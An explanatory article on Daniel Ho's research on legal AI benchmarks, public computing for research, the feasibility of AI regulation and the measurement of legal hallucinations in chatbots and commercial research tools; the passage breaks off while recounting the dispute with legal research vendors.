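# Daniel E. Ho on AI Regulation, Legal Hallucinations and AI in Government

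## Daniel Ho, his lab and the research behind his views

Daniel E. Ho is a legal scholar and political scientist at Stanford University who studies how governments regulate and use artificial intelligence. He directs the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which builds and tests data tools with public agencies. He has co-written nearly all his work on AI, often with a student as first author. He and his co-authors argue that a rule for AI is only as good as the means of carrying it out, that legal AI needs public testing before lawyers and courts trust it, and that governments should use AI but test it on their own cases.

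His main field is administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how they must do it. According to Stanford Law School's profile *Daniel E. Ho*, he has a bachelor's degree from Berkeley (2000), a doctorate from Harvard (2004) and a law degree from Yale (2005). He clerked for Judge Stephen F. Williams on the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency decisions. At Stanford he is a professor of law, of political science and, by courtesy, of computer science. He is also an associate director of Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

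Ho has also worked for the government he writes about. His Stanford University biography says he has advised the US Department of Labor on responsible AI and served as a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends better procedures to agencies. In April 2022, according to Stanford Law School, the Secretary of Commerce appointed him to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee first met on May 4, 2022, and its members included academics and people from Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The US Department of Commerce said it would also set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement to advise on bias, data security and civil rights. Terms last three years, so a single term would have ended in spring 2025, and his current biography describes the committee post in the past tense. He now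 serves on California's Gubernatorial Innovation Council.

### How RegLab works, and who works there

A typical RegLab project starts with an agency that has a problem and data about it. The lab works with the agency's staff to build a tool or design a trial, then measures what happens and publishes the result. In October 2026, for example, RegLab announced that it would work with Colorado and Maryland to develop, pilot and test a tool to simplify enrollment for unemployment insurance. Published findings can be uncomfortable for the partner agency. RegLab researchers found racial disparities in how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chose taxpayers to audit, and in 2023 the IRS overhauled its selection methods.

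This way of working gives the researchers data that outsiders rarely see. It also means that the lab often evaluates tools it helped to build, so readers have reason to look closely at how each evaluation was done. However, RegLab is the independent evaluator for AskCA, a digital assistant that helps Californians find state and local services.

Several collaborators recur in Ho's work. Neel Guha studied for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, and became an associate professor at Columbia Law School in 2026. He shared first authorship of the group's main article on AI regulation with Christie Lawrence, and he still writes with Ho, most recently on which institutions should build legal benchmarks. Lawrence and Isaac Cui won a best paper award in 2023 for work on whether federal agencies have the capacity to carry out binding AI rules. Matthew Dahl, Varun Magesh, Faiz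 Surani and Mirac Suzgun worked with Ho on the studies of how often AI gets the law wrong, and Surani and Magesh also helped build a tool that searches statutes for obsolete requirements. Peter Henderson was first author of the group's work on legal training data.

### Testing language models on law

The group's first tests of language models on law sought to explain why earlier teams had found that training a model on legal text improved its performance on legal tasks only slightly or not at all. A larger gain seemed likely because law schools teach that legal language is distinct in its vocabulary and reasoning. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the existing tests were too easy to show a difference.

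The researchers built a harder test, CaseHOLD. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare AI systems, with just over 53,000 multiple-choice questions. When American judges cite a case, they often add in parentheses what the earlier court held. The researchers removed that text, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. The four wrong answers are real holdings from other cases. A program chose them for wording close to the right answer, with a limit on similarity so that the question stayed answerable. A law student who tried a pilot version got 94% right.

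Zheng and colleagues tested BERT, which Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of raw text before being adapted to a task. They gave one copy of BERT twice the usual amount of general pretraining, so that extra training time could not explain the result. They then trained another version from scratch on roughly three million US court decisions, with a vocabulary drawn from legal text. On CaseHOLD, the first version had an F1 score of 62.3 and the second 69.5. F1 balances false alarms against misses, and on a test like this it is close to the percentage of right answers. The gain was under two points on two easier tasks, spotting sentences that overrule a precedent and unfair terms of service.

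Legal pretraining also helped most where labeled examples were scarce. With a single training example the advantage was 17.6 points, and it shrank as the researchers supplied more. Legal pretraining therefore seems to help when a task is hard, close to the language of court opinions and short of labeled data. A lot of legal work fits that description, and labeled data is scarce because lawyers have to do the labeling. The evidence that closeness to legal language matters is the weakest, since it comes from three tasks, only one of which showed a large gain. When the researchers gave more weight to the most distinctively legal questions in CaseHOLD, the advantage grew by less than a point.

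A few months later Ho joined more than 100 people in writing *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long survey that coined the term foundation model for a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Ho co-wrote the section on uses in law and the one on how US law applies to the models themselves. In the first, he and his co-authors hoped the models could improve access to justice, since about 86% of low-income Americans with civil legal problems report getting inadequate legal help or none. They worried about the models' precision, because a false statement in court can bring sanctions on the lawyer who makes it.

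The law section also describes an exchange with GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. Asked whether courts enforce clauses that fix damages in advance, GPT-3 correctly answered that they generally do unless the sum is exorbitant. The researchers then described a contract for a Toyota Corolla with one million dollars in damages for late delivery, and GPT-3 awarded the million. It did so again when they added the word "exorbitant" to the facts, on the ground that the parties had set the price themselves. This is one anecdote about a model from 2020, but it shows the difference between stating a rule and applying it, and the group later built tests around that difference.

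Training on law also takes a great deal of legal text. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) gathered about 256 gigabytes of it from 35 sources, including court opinions, contracts, statutes and agency records. They also wanted to see what AI developers could learn from courts about filtering private or offensive material out of training data, which developers mostly did by ad hoc rules. Courts have long argued over the same trade-off. US federal courts redact birth dates, account numbers and the names of minors but normally publish the names of litigants, while German judgments leave out all identifying information. Henderson and colleagues suggested the US rules as a minimum, and noted that much of current practice fell short even of that.

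Their most striking result concerns toxicity filters, programs that score text for offensiveness so that developers can remove it. The researchers ran four filters on quotations from the Supreme Court. One came from *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage, and quoted the ban at issue. Another was the holding of *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that a Black descendant of slaves could not be a citizen. All four filters gave *Loving* the higher toxicity score (on the most sensitive one, 0.94 against 0.54). A developer who deleted whole documents based on such scores could remove a landmark civil rights decision and keep *Dred Scott*. The filters date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the underlying difficulty, that quoting an offensive statement differs from making one, is less likely to go away. The researchers admit that the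 law doesn't settle it either. They claim only that judges and legislators made legal rules in public, not that those rules are the best ones.

By then, GPT-3 and its successors could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a handful of examples. A benchmark no longer needed thousands of labeled items for training, which made it more practical to test many different skills. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published 44 starter tasks in *LegalBench* and asked lawyers and computer scientists to send in more. The full version (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) has 162 tasks from 36 sources, and its 40 authors include law professors, practicing lawyers and computer scientists. Some tasks rework existing datasets. Others come from material that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier projects and never released, and the authors wrote the rest for the benchmark.

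LegalBench is organized around the steps American law schools teach students for analyzing a case: find the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts, and reach a conclusion. It adds two skills, reading legal documents and following legal arguments. The scores below are averages out of 100 for GPT-4, the strongest of the 20 models tested in 2023.

| Kind of reasoning | Example of a task | GPT-4 in 2023 |
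|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about public benefits? | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action? | 59.2 |
| Rule-application | Explain how a given rule applies to given facts | 82.2 (free of errors) |
| Rule-conclusion | Does sales law or the common law govern a contract to sell a bicycle? | 89.9 |
| Interpretation | Does this clause let one party inspect the other's books? | 75.2 |
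| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? | 79.4 |

The models tested have long since been replaced, but the pattern in their scores is still interesting. GPT-4 did best when the prompt supplied the rule and worst when it had to recall the law from memory. Guha and colleagues connect that weakness with hallucination, which is output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by its source. The recall score is based on only five tasks, however, while nearly three-quarters of the benchmark tests interpretation, much of it of contracts. The texts are short, the law is mostly American, and every question has one right answer, so LegalBench does not test how a model handles a point on which good lawyers would disagree.

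An obvious remedy for a language model's poor recall is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents and the model then answers from them instead of from memory. Companies that sell legal research tools adopted RAG, and Ho's group then measured how often such tools still hallucinate.

### The case for public research capacity

Zheng and colleagues could pretrain their own version of BERT at a university, but almost no academic could pretrain a model like GPT-3. In 2021 OpenAI had not released GPT-3 and let only a limited pool of people query it. Bommasani and colleagues warned that research on the most important models was moving out of reach of anyone outside a few companies. They cited the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as examples of what public money can build, and suggested a similar publicly funded project for computing.

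Ho helped develop the detailed plan for a national research cloud. In early 2020, according to Stanford HAI, the institute asked the federal government to set up a task force on the cloud, with support from 22 of the top 30 computer science universities. Congress passed a law creating the task force that December. In a policy course at Stanford Law School, Ho, King and colleagues (2021) then developed *Building a National AI Research Resource*, which describes what the cloud might look like. They cited a drain of talent from academia: in 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into academia as into industry, but ten years later two-thirds went to industry and fewer than a quarter to academia.

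They argued mainly that computing power and data have to be provided together, because powerful machines are of little use to a researcher without data, and agencies will not share sensitive data without a secure place to analyze it. They proposed that the government start by paying for time on commercial clouds, which is quick, while it pilots its own machines, which cost less when demand is nearly constant. University faculty would get a basic allowance without a grant application. Agencies could also get subsidized computing if they contributed valuable data that they had never released. That last idea fits the rest of Ho's work, since it would give government some capacity to build and test AI itself.

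Ho and his colleagues disclosed that Stanford had an interest in the outcome. The university had lobbied for the law, as had Russell Wald, one of the four authors. HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and a plan to buy commercial cloud time would send business to some of those firms. The authors state that no donor took part in the research. These interests don't refute the case for public computing, but much of that case came from people who stood to use it.

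The official task force reached a similar conclusion. Its final report, according to HPCwire, called for $2.6 billion over six years and left the funding to Congress. That is roughly $430 million a year for researchers nationwide. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the resource, and Wald urged them to pass it in a piece for Stanford HAI. In the meantime, the National Science Foundation opened a smaller pilot in January 2024. Even a fully funded resource would probably not let universities match the big companies. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the gap between private models and those open to the community to stay large or grow. But the resource could still support the kind of testing that Ho's group does, which needs far less computing than training a leading model.

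Ho also applied the idea internationally. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a 2022 paper by Zhang, Lawrence, Ho and five others, proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute where like-minded countries would do AI research together. In December 2025, Ho and seven Stanford colleagues asked the White House science office to support large academic teams for AI-enabled discovery.

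## Whether AI regulation can do what it sets out to do

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for AI safety standards, independent audits and an agency that would license advanced systems. Senators from both parties soon proposed similar laws. Ho and ten co-authors thought these ideas would be much harder to carry out than their supporters assumed. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), they warned that hurried rules could fail or backfire. They made the full case in a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024).

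The title borrows a term from AI research, where the alignment problem is that a system may pursue the goal its designers set and still do something they never wanted. Lawmakers similarly turn a value such as fairness into an objective that someone can check, and hope that companies will behave accordingly. Regulatory misalignment occurs when what a rule does in practice differs from what lawmakers wanted.

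Sometimes a rule doesn't reduce the harm it targets, which Guha and colleagues call regulatory mismatch, or vertical misalignment. US hiring guidance, for example, treats selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Many companies use that figure as a target for their hiring software, and they commonly meet it by removing any information that correlates strongly with race or sex. If that information also predicted job performance, removing it makes the software less accurate without clearly making it fairer.

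In other cases, two goals of regulation conflict. The article calls this value conflict, or horizontal misalignment. An agency that wants to measure racial bias needs data on race, but privacy law tells federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. When an executive order on racial equity required agencies to look for disparities in their programs, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work.

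Guha and colleagues then test each proposal for technical and institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if methods exist to do what it demands. It can fail this test because the technology is missing (in 2023 nobody could reliably watermark AI-written text), because experts define the goal in incompatible ways, or because the available methods force a trade-off that lawmakers never discussed. A rule is institutionally feasible if an agency or other body has the staff, powers and information to carry it out. By their count, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into government. They leave out political feasibility, or what Congress could pass, and acknowledge that lawmakers may sometimes choose an imperfect rule because it's the one they can get.

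### Disclosure and registration

Disclosure rules require the developers or users of AI to give the public information, such as which systems an agency uses, how well a system performs, or why it rejected a particular loan application. They are popular partly because a regulator can demand "relevant" information without knowing much about the technology.

Some of that information doesn't exist. Researchers have many methods for explaining a model's output but little agreement on how to judge the explanations, and developers can't reliably forecast a project's harms before anyone uses it. Where the information does exist, someone has to check it. AI disclosures are often compared to nutrition labels. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry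 because regulators did so little testing.

Even a simple list of AI systems is hard to compile. A team of about thirty Stanford students needed over a year to catalog the AI that federal agencies were using. When agencies later had to publish their own lists, Customs and Border Protection left out its facial scanning of travelers, and its parent department added the system only after academic researchers pointed out the gap. Guha and colleagues would rather have developers disclose how a system performs than how they built it. They would provide this information when somebody can act on it, such as when a hospital is choosing a diagnostic tool or a doctor is deciding whether to follow its advice.

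Registration sends the information to the government and usually comes with a ban on using unregistered models. Some proposals cover any model used in a sensitive field such as law enforcement. Others cover only advanced models, so the regulator needs a way to identify them. One draft bill defined them by a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and others by the amount of computing used in training.

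Guha and colleagues doubt that such thresholds track risk for long. Smaller models catch up with larger ones, and users can add abilities after release through further training or by connecting a model to other software. A developer could also deliberately tune a model to fail the test. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia legally did something similar by designing slower chips that fell below the limit.

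A broad definition could instead bring in too many filings. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already held more than 120,000 of them when the article was written, and a regulator that received filings for even a small share might miss the ones that mattered. Enforcement is no easier. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, and one study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation. The possible fines ran to thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them.

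They would keep only a light version of registration that gives each model an identity, so that a regulator can tell whether two reports of harm concern the same system. They also suggest that developers register safety tests before running them, as drug companies do with trials, which would make the results harder to manipulate.

### Licensing

Licensing goes further because it makes an activity illegal until the government approves it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Applicants would have to test their models before release, report incidents and accept audits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licenses for dominant platforms, defined by their sales and number of users. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released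 ChatGPT, so a rule based on market size can fail to cover the company that matters most.

To license a product, a regulator has to write the standard in advance, which works best when the regulator knows how people will use the product. Car crash tests, for example, imitate real crashes. A foundation model has no single use for a test to imitate. Its developer also keeps changing it, so the regulator must decide which updates require a new license.

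The United States already licenses some AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, the first in 1995. So licensing is feasible at least where a product has a narrow purpose and an experienced agency reviews it. Even there, licensing is an imperfect fit, since a model trained at one hospital may perform worse at another. The FDA has explored approving certain future updates in advance, but that wouldn't cover using a device on new kinds of patients.

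Guha and colleagues worry most about how licensing would affect competition. They cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion, and they suspect that some AI companies favor licensing because it would keep rivals out. Their evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the occupations it covered, but other studies found that it improved quality in health care jobs that had been unregulated. Neither drugs nor occupations closely resemble AI. Training a leading model already costs more than most companies can raise, so a license may add little to the difficulty of entering the market. The objection is stronger for universities and small groups that modify existing models, if the license covers them.

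As a first step, they suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before any general rule exists. They also advise against a single new AI agency. At least eight federal bodies already regulate some use of AI, from self-driving cars to stockbroking, and a new agency would have to take over their powers or coordinate with them all.

### AI audits

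An AI audit examines an AI system against a standard. New York City passed one of the first US laws to require such audits. Employers there must have an independent auditor check their hiring software for bias. The city delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what the audit was supposed to contain. Its final rule named specific measures, such as comparisons of selection rates by sex and race, but disputes about the details continued.

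The problem with the standard may ease as professional bodies agree on definitions, though that can take decades. The FBI and the federal standards institute began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the first standard appeared in 1986. Auditors also need practice. In an earlier study, Ho found that health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. A randomized trial showed that training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

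Independence is harder to secure, because the company under audit usually pays the auditor. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but let people read the report only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another vendor, framed the questions for its own auditors and had also lobbied for New York's law. These are only two cases from one industry. Better evidence comes from randomized trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid with government money.

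The government could solve that problem by doing all the auditing itself, but no agency has the staff. Guha and colleagues therefore propose private auditors overseen by a public body. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects the work of accounting firms, and research suggests that its inspections have improved audits in the United States and abroad. Inspections don't guarantee good audits, however, and the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022.

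### How far agencies carried out earlier AI rules

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) tested the argument about institutional capacity by checking whether the government had done what three binding federal measures required. Two were executive orders, one on American leadership in AI and one on trustworthy AI in government. The third was the AI in Government Act of 2020, which called for guidance and resources to help agencies use AI. The researchers divided the texts into 45 requirements and searched in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met.

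Lawrence, Cui and Ho could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the federal AI requirements they examined. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Roughly half or more had not published the required inventory of their AI uses, including agencies known to be using machine learning. In an accompanying white paper, the researchers attributed the failures to a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap."

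Lawrence and colleagues searched only public material, so an agency that did the work but didn't publicize it would count as having failed. That matters less for the plans and inventories, which agencies were required to publish. The orders were also vague about which agencies they covered and what counted as AI, so some agencies may have published nothing because they were confused or believed the rule didn't apply. Lawrence and colleagues accept this and treat the vagueness as part of the explanation. Their count also gives a small task the same weight as a large one. But the GAO reached a similar conclusion a year later, finding that the government had still not produced required guidance on buying and using AI or created an official job category for AI specialists.

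Compliance then improved a good deal. A 2023 executive order by President Biden and detailed instructions from the White House budget office required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Ho co-wrote, found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they used no AI. Under the earlier order, the figure for plans was 12%. The GAO also found that 13 other requirements of the new order, due in March 2024, had all been fully implemented.

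The jump from 12% to 86% overstates the change somewhat, because the two figures cover different sets of agencies and the second includes only large ones. Across all 266 agencies examined, 55 had published a plan or statement, and 30% had publicly named a chief AI officer. Of the officers named, 89% already had another senior job. Many of the plans lacked detail. Among 42 agencies with full plans, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and nine explained how the safeguards would work. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI.

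Both studies look at rules the government set for itself, and they mostly count paperwork. They are indirect evidence about whether the government could judge a company's most advanced model, which takes different skills and usually meets more resistance. Still, an agency that can't list its own AI systems is unlikely to keep a good list of everyone else's. The follow-up also shows that agencies' performance can change quickly when the instructions are clear and the White House pays attention.

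### Reporting harm and gathering evidence

Guha and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to a lack of information. A few companies know how their models fail, and the government mostly learns what those companies choose to tell it. Guha and colleagues put adverse event reporting first among their remedies. People who see an AI system cause or threaten harm would report it to a public body, which would look for patterns in the reports.

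Guha and colleagues sketch a reporting system in which some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. Reports could describe actual harm, such as a wrong diagnosis by a medical system, or something that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a model producing information about dangerous pathogens. The agency running the system would pass each report to whichever regulator already covers the field. If no regulator did, the agency would have found a gap in the law.

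Government agencies have collected incident reports in other industries for years. Manufacturers and importers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency publishes the reports and uses them to monitor risks. The Federal Aviation Administration collects reports on air safety, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency collects reports on cyberattacks.

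Adverse event reporting probably needs less capacity than licensing and other alternatives, but it does need some. The proposal leaves hard questions open, including who must report and how serious an event has to be. A patient may not know that software contributed to a wrong diagnosis, and companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet. The clinical trial database shows that a reporting duty can go unmet when officials don't enforce it.

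The group applies the same preference for evidence to open foundation models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to gather information relevant to causing a pandemic. Some lawmakers and commentators wanted to restrict open models in response. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. They argued that restrictions should depend on how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already find or do, and that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might prevent more harm.

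That comparison covered the chatbots of 2023, and models have become far more capable since. The method still makes sense, but somebody has to repeat the comparison for each generation of models, and the answer may change. Openness also has benefits. A Google project that scans open-source software has found more than 30,000 problems, and Guha and colleagues expect outside researchers to find faults in open models in a similar way. They concede that openness may make misuse easier and that sensitive areas may need controls. A stronger objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a mistaken judgment about added risk cannot be undone.

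Ho and several of the same co-authors developed these ideas in *Science*. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024) argued that policy on open models should be based on the risk they add. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it, for instance by encouraging testing before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Ho also contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a group the state's governor had convened. The report recommended adverse event reporting.

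### The case for legislating first

People who favor licensing can accept nearly all of these difficulties and still reject the conclusion. Societies license surgeons and nuclear plants because the public can't judge their safety beforehand and a mistake may be irreversible. Advanced AI looks similar to supporters of licensing, and regulators who wait for reports of harm would act too late if the first report were of a catastrophe. The advocates that Guha and colleagues cite, including researchers at OpenAI, argued that control may have to begin before release because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model during testing.

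They can also say that governments build capacity by legislating, since agencies rarely hire experts to enforce a law before it passes. Several of the article's own examples support this. U.S. accounting standards developed after regulators required public companies to have audits, following the 1929 stock market crash. The accounting oversight board that Guha and colleagues want to copy did not exist until Congress created it, and the FDA learned to assess medical AI by doing it. The improvement that Wang and colleagues found came after a more demanding order, not after a pause to prepare. The article also sets politics aside, so it barely addresses the concern of a senator who thinks the chance to pass a law may not come again.

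The reply is that a weak license can be worse than none, because it may protect the companies that hold it and reassure the public about models that nobody has properly examined. Lawmakers can also build capacity by starting with smaller duties, such as reporting, and adding to them later.

The disagreement therefore depends on what kind of harm people expect from AI. If most harms will be frequent and limited, like biased hiring or wrong diagnoses, a government can reasonably wait to learn from the early ones, and requiring licenses too early has real drawbacks. If the worst harms could arrive suddenly and be impossible to undo, even a clumsy check before release may be worth having. Evidence about agencies can't settle which kind of harm to expect, because that depends on the models.

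The article's tests might be applied to Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a current bill that has not become law, though this analysis is not Ho's own. The bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. Under those tests, the approval requirement is a license, whatever the bill calls it.

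To be technically feasible, the bill would need a definition of "advanced" that lasts as small models improve, and a rule for deciding when an update needs fresh approval. A test for a few specific dangers would be easier to write than one for fairness or general trustworthiness. Limiting approval to the most advanced models would answer the objection about volume by keeping the number of applications small. The bigger doubt about institutional feasibility is staffing, because the regulator would have to compete with the developer's salaries to hire people who can find dangers that the developer missed. The record on compliance plans offers little reassurance, since publishing a plan is far easier than telling a large company that it may not release its product.

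How well an approval requirement fits the problem depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Approval could stop a risky release by an American company, but it would do less about a foreign model that anyone can download. If the main fear is an engineered pandemic, the article's reasoning suggests that Congress should also look at laboratories and suppliers. These limits don't make approval unworkable, but they suggest that the bill's value would depend heavily on its budget, its definition of an advanced model and its rule for updates.

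## How often AI gets the law wrong, and who should measure it

Ho wants regulators to act on evidence about how AI fails, and he and his co-authors have collected some of that evidence in law. In May 2023 a Manhattan lawyer became notorious for a brief, written largely by ChatGPT, that cited nonexistent court decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts raised the problem in his next annual report on the federal courts, as Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) recounts. Nobody had yet measured how common such errors were.

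### What chatbots know about federal cases

For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, which hold trials. They asked 14 kinds of question of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta. The easy questions asked for basic facts, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked whether the court had affirmed the decision below, or asked the model to name an earlier case that the opinion cites. The hardest asked about substance, including the holding, which is the rule a case stands for.

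The researchers used existing legal databases to build an answer key for nine kinds of question. They counted a statement as a hallucination if it didn't match the legal facts, for example if a model named the wrong judge as an opinion's author. They did not count refusals to answer.

No database could supply the correct answers for the other five kinds of question. The researchers instead took 100 cases from each level, asked each question twice at a setting that lets answers vary, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. One query asked for the central holding of *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company* in no more than two sentences. The first answer was that the Court had limited what an insurer owes for a lost ship to the ship's actual value, and the second was that it had decided when a foreign insurance company may sue in federal court.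 GPT-4 marked the answers as inconsistent, so the researchers counted a hallucination without looking up the real holding.

This method misses errors that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate, and the true rate may be much higher. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton later checked 300 of the study's answers about holdings by hand and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

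In the January 2024 preprint, Dahl and colleagues reported hallucination rates from 69% for GPT-3.5 to 88% for Llama 2. The published version adds GPT-4, which had the lowest rate, and gives a range of 58% to 88%. Both ranges cover only the questions with an answer key.

The rates also depend on how the researchers prompted the models. The published figures come from prompts that began with three sample questions and answers, which made the models more likely to guess. When GPT-4 was asked to quote a Supreme Court opinion without samples, it declined 69% of the time and made up a quotation 31% of the time. With samples, it declined 15% of the time and made one up 85% of the time. It almost never produced a real quotation either way. So the rate partly measures how readily a model guesses, and a model that often declines can score well without knowing more law.

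The models performed worst on cases from the lower courts, where most people encounter the law. GPT-4 always identified the Supreme Court, because the form of the citation reveals it, but it named the wrong court for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of district court cases. The models did better on famous cases and worse on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest ones. They did little better than chance at judging whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed with each other.

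Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what a justice had argued in a dissent they never wrote. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true in 69% of the Supreme Court examples, and GPT-3.5 in 34%. Llama 2 rarely did, but often only because it answered that the case or the justice didn't exist. This matters most for people who represent themselves in court, because they are more likely to start from a wrong idea of the law.

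The models were overconfident too. The researchers estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten more times and counting how often it repeated its original answer. If a model gives the same answer eight times in ten, it should be right about 80% of the time. On average, confidence and accuracy differed by 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its consistency was a poorer guide to whether it was right than GPT-3.5's.

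Ho later studied a related weakness with Suzgun and others in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). They told models that the speaker believed something false, then asked whether the speaker believed it. The right answer is yes, but models often corrected the false claim instead. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% when the belief was true to 64% when it was false. A tool that interviews clients has to keep track of what they believe, even when they are wrong.

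### Testing products sold as "hallucination-free"

Lawyers could reply that people should research cases with products built for the job instead of a general chatbot. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, so the model answers from documents it has just fetched. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, both made claims about their products' accuracy without publishing evidence. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations," and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

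For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on place or time, such as a rule that differs between appeals courts or a precedent that a court has overruled. Thirty concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

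The researchers graded each answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether the sources it cited supported it, which they call groundedness. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes," with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. A refusal, or "yes" with no citation, is incomplete. "No" is a hallucination. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a hallucination, even though the answer is correct and the case is real, because *Miranda* is about police questioning and doesn't support the answer.

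An answer from LexisNexis's product, Lexis+ AI, shows why the second step matters. It described *Arturo D.*, a California decision that allowed police to search a car for a driver's identity documents, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, and the link worked, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A lawyer who relied on the answer would have cited both the overruled decision and the case that overruled it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A search is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read the source to catch this kind of error.

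| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Without retrieval, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). So retrieval reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The 17% rate for Ask Practical Law AI makes it look more reliable than it was, because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

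The products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found the right documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Better search would not have prevented one of its errors, an answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

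### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues had asked Thomson Reuters for access three times, and the company had refused. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, a tool on the Westlaw platform that draws on practical guides by the company's lawyers rather than the full body of cases and statutes.

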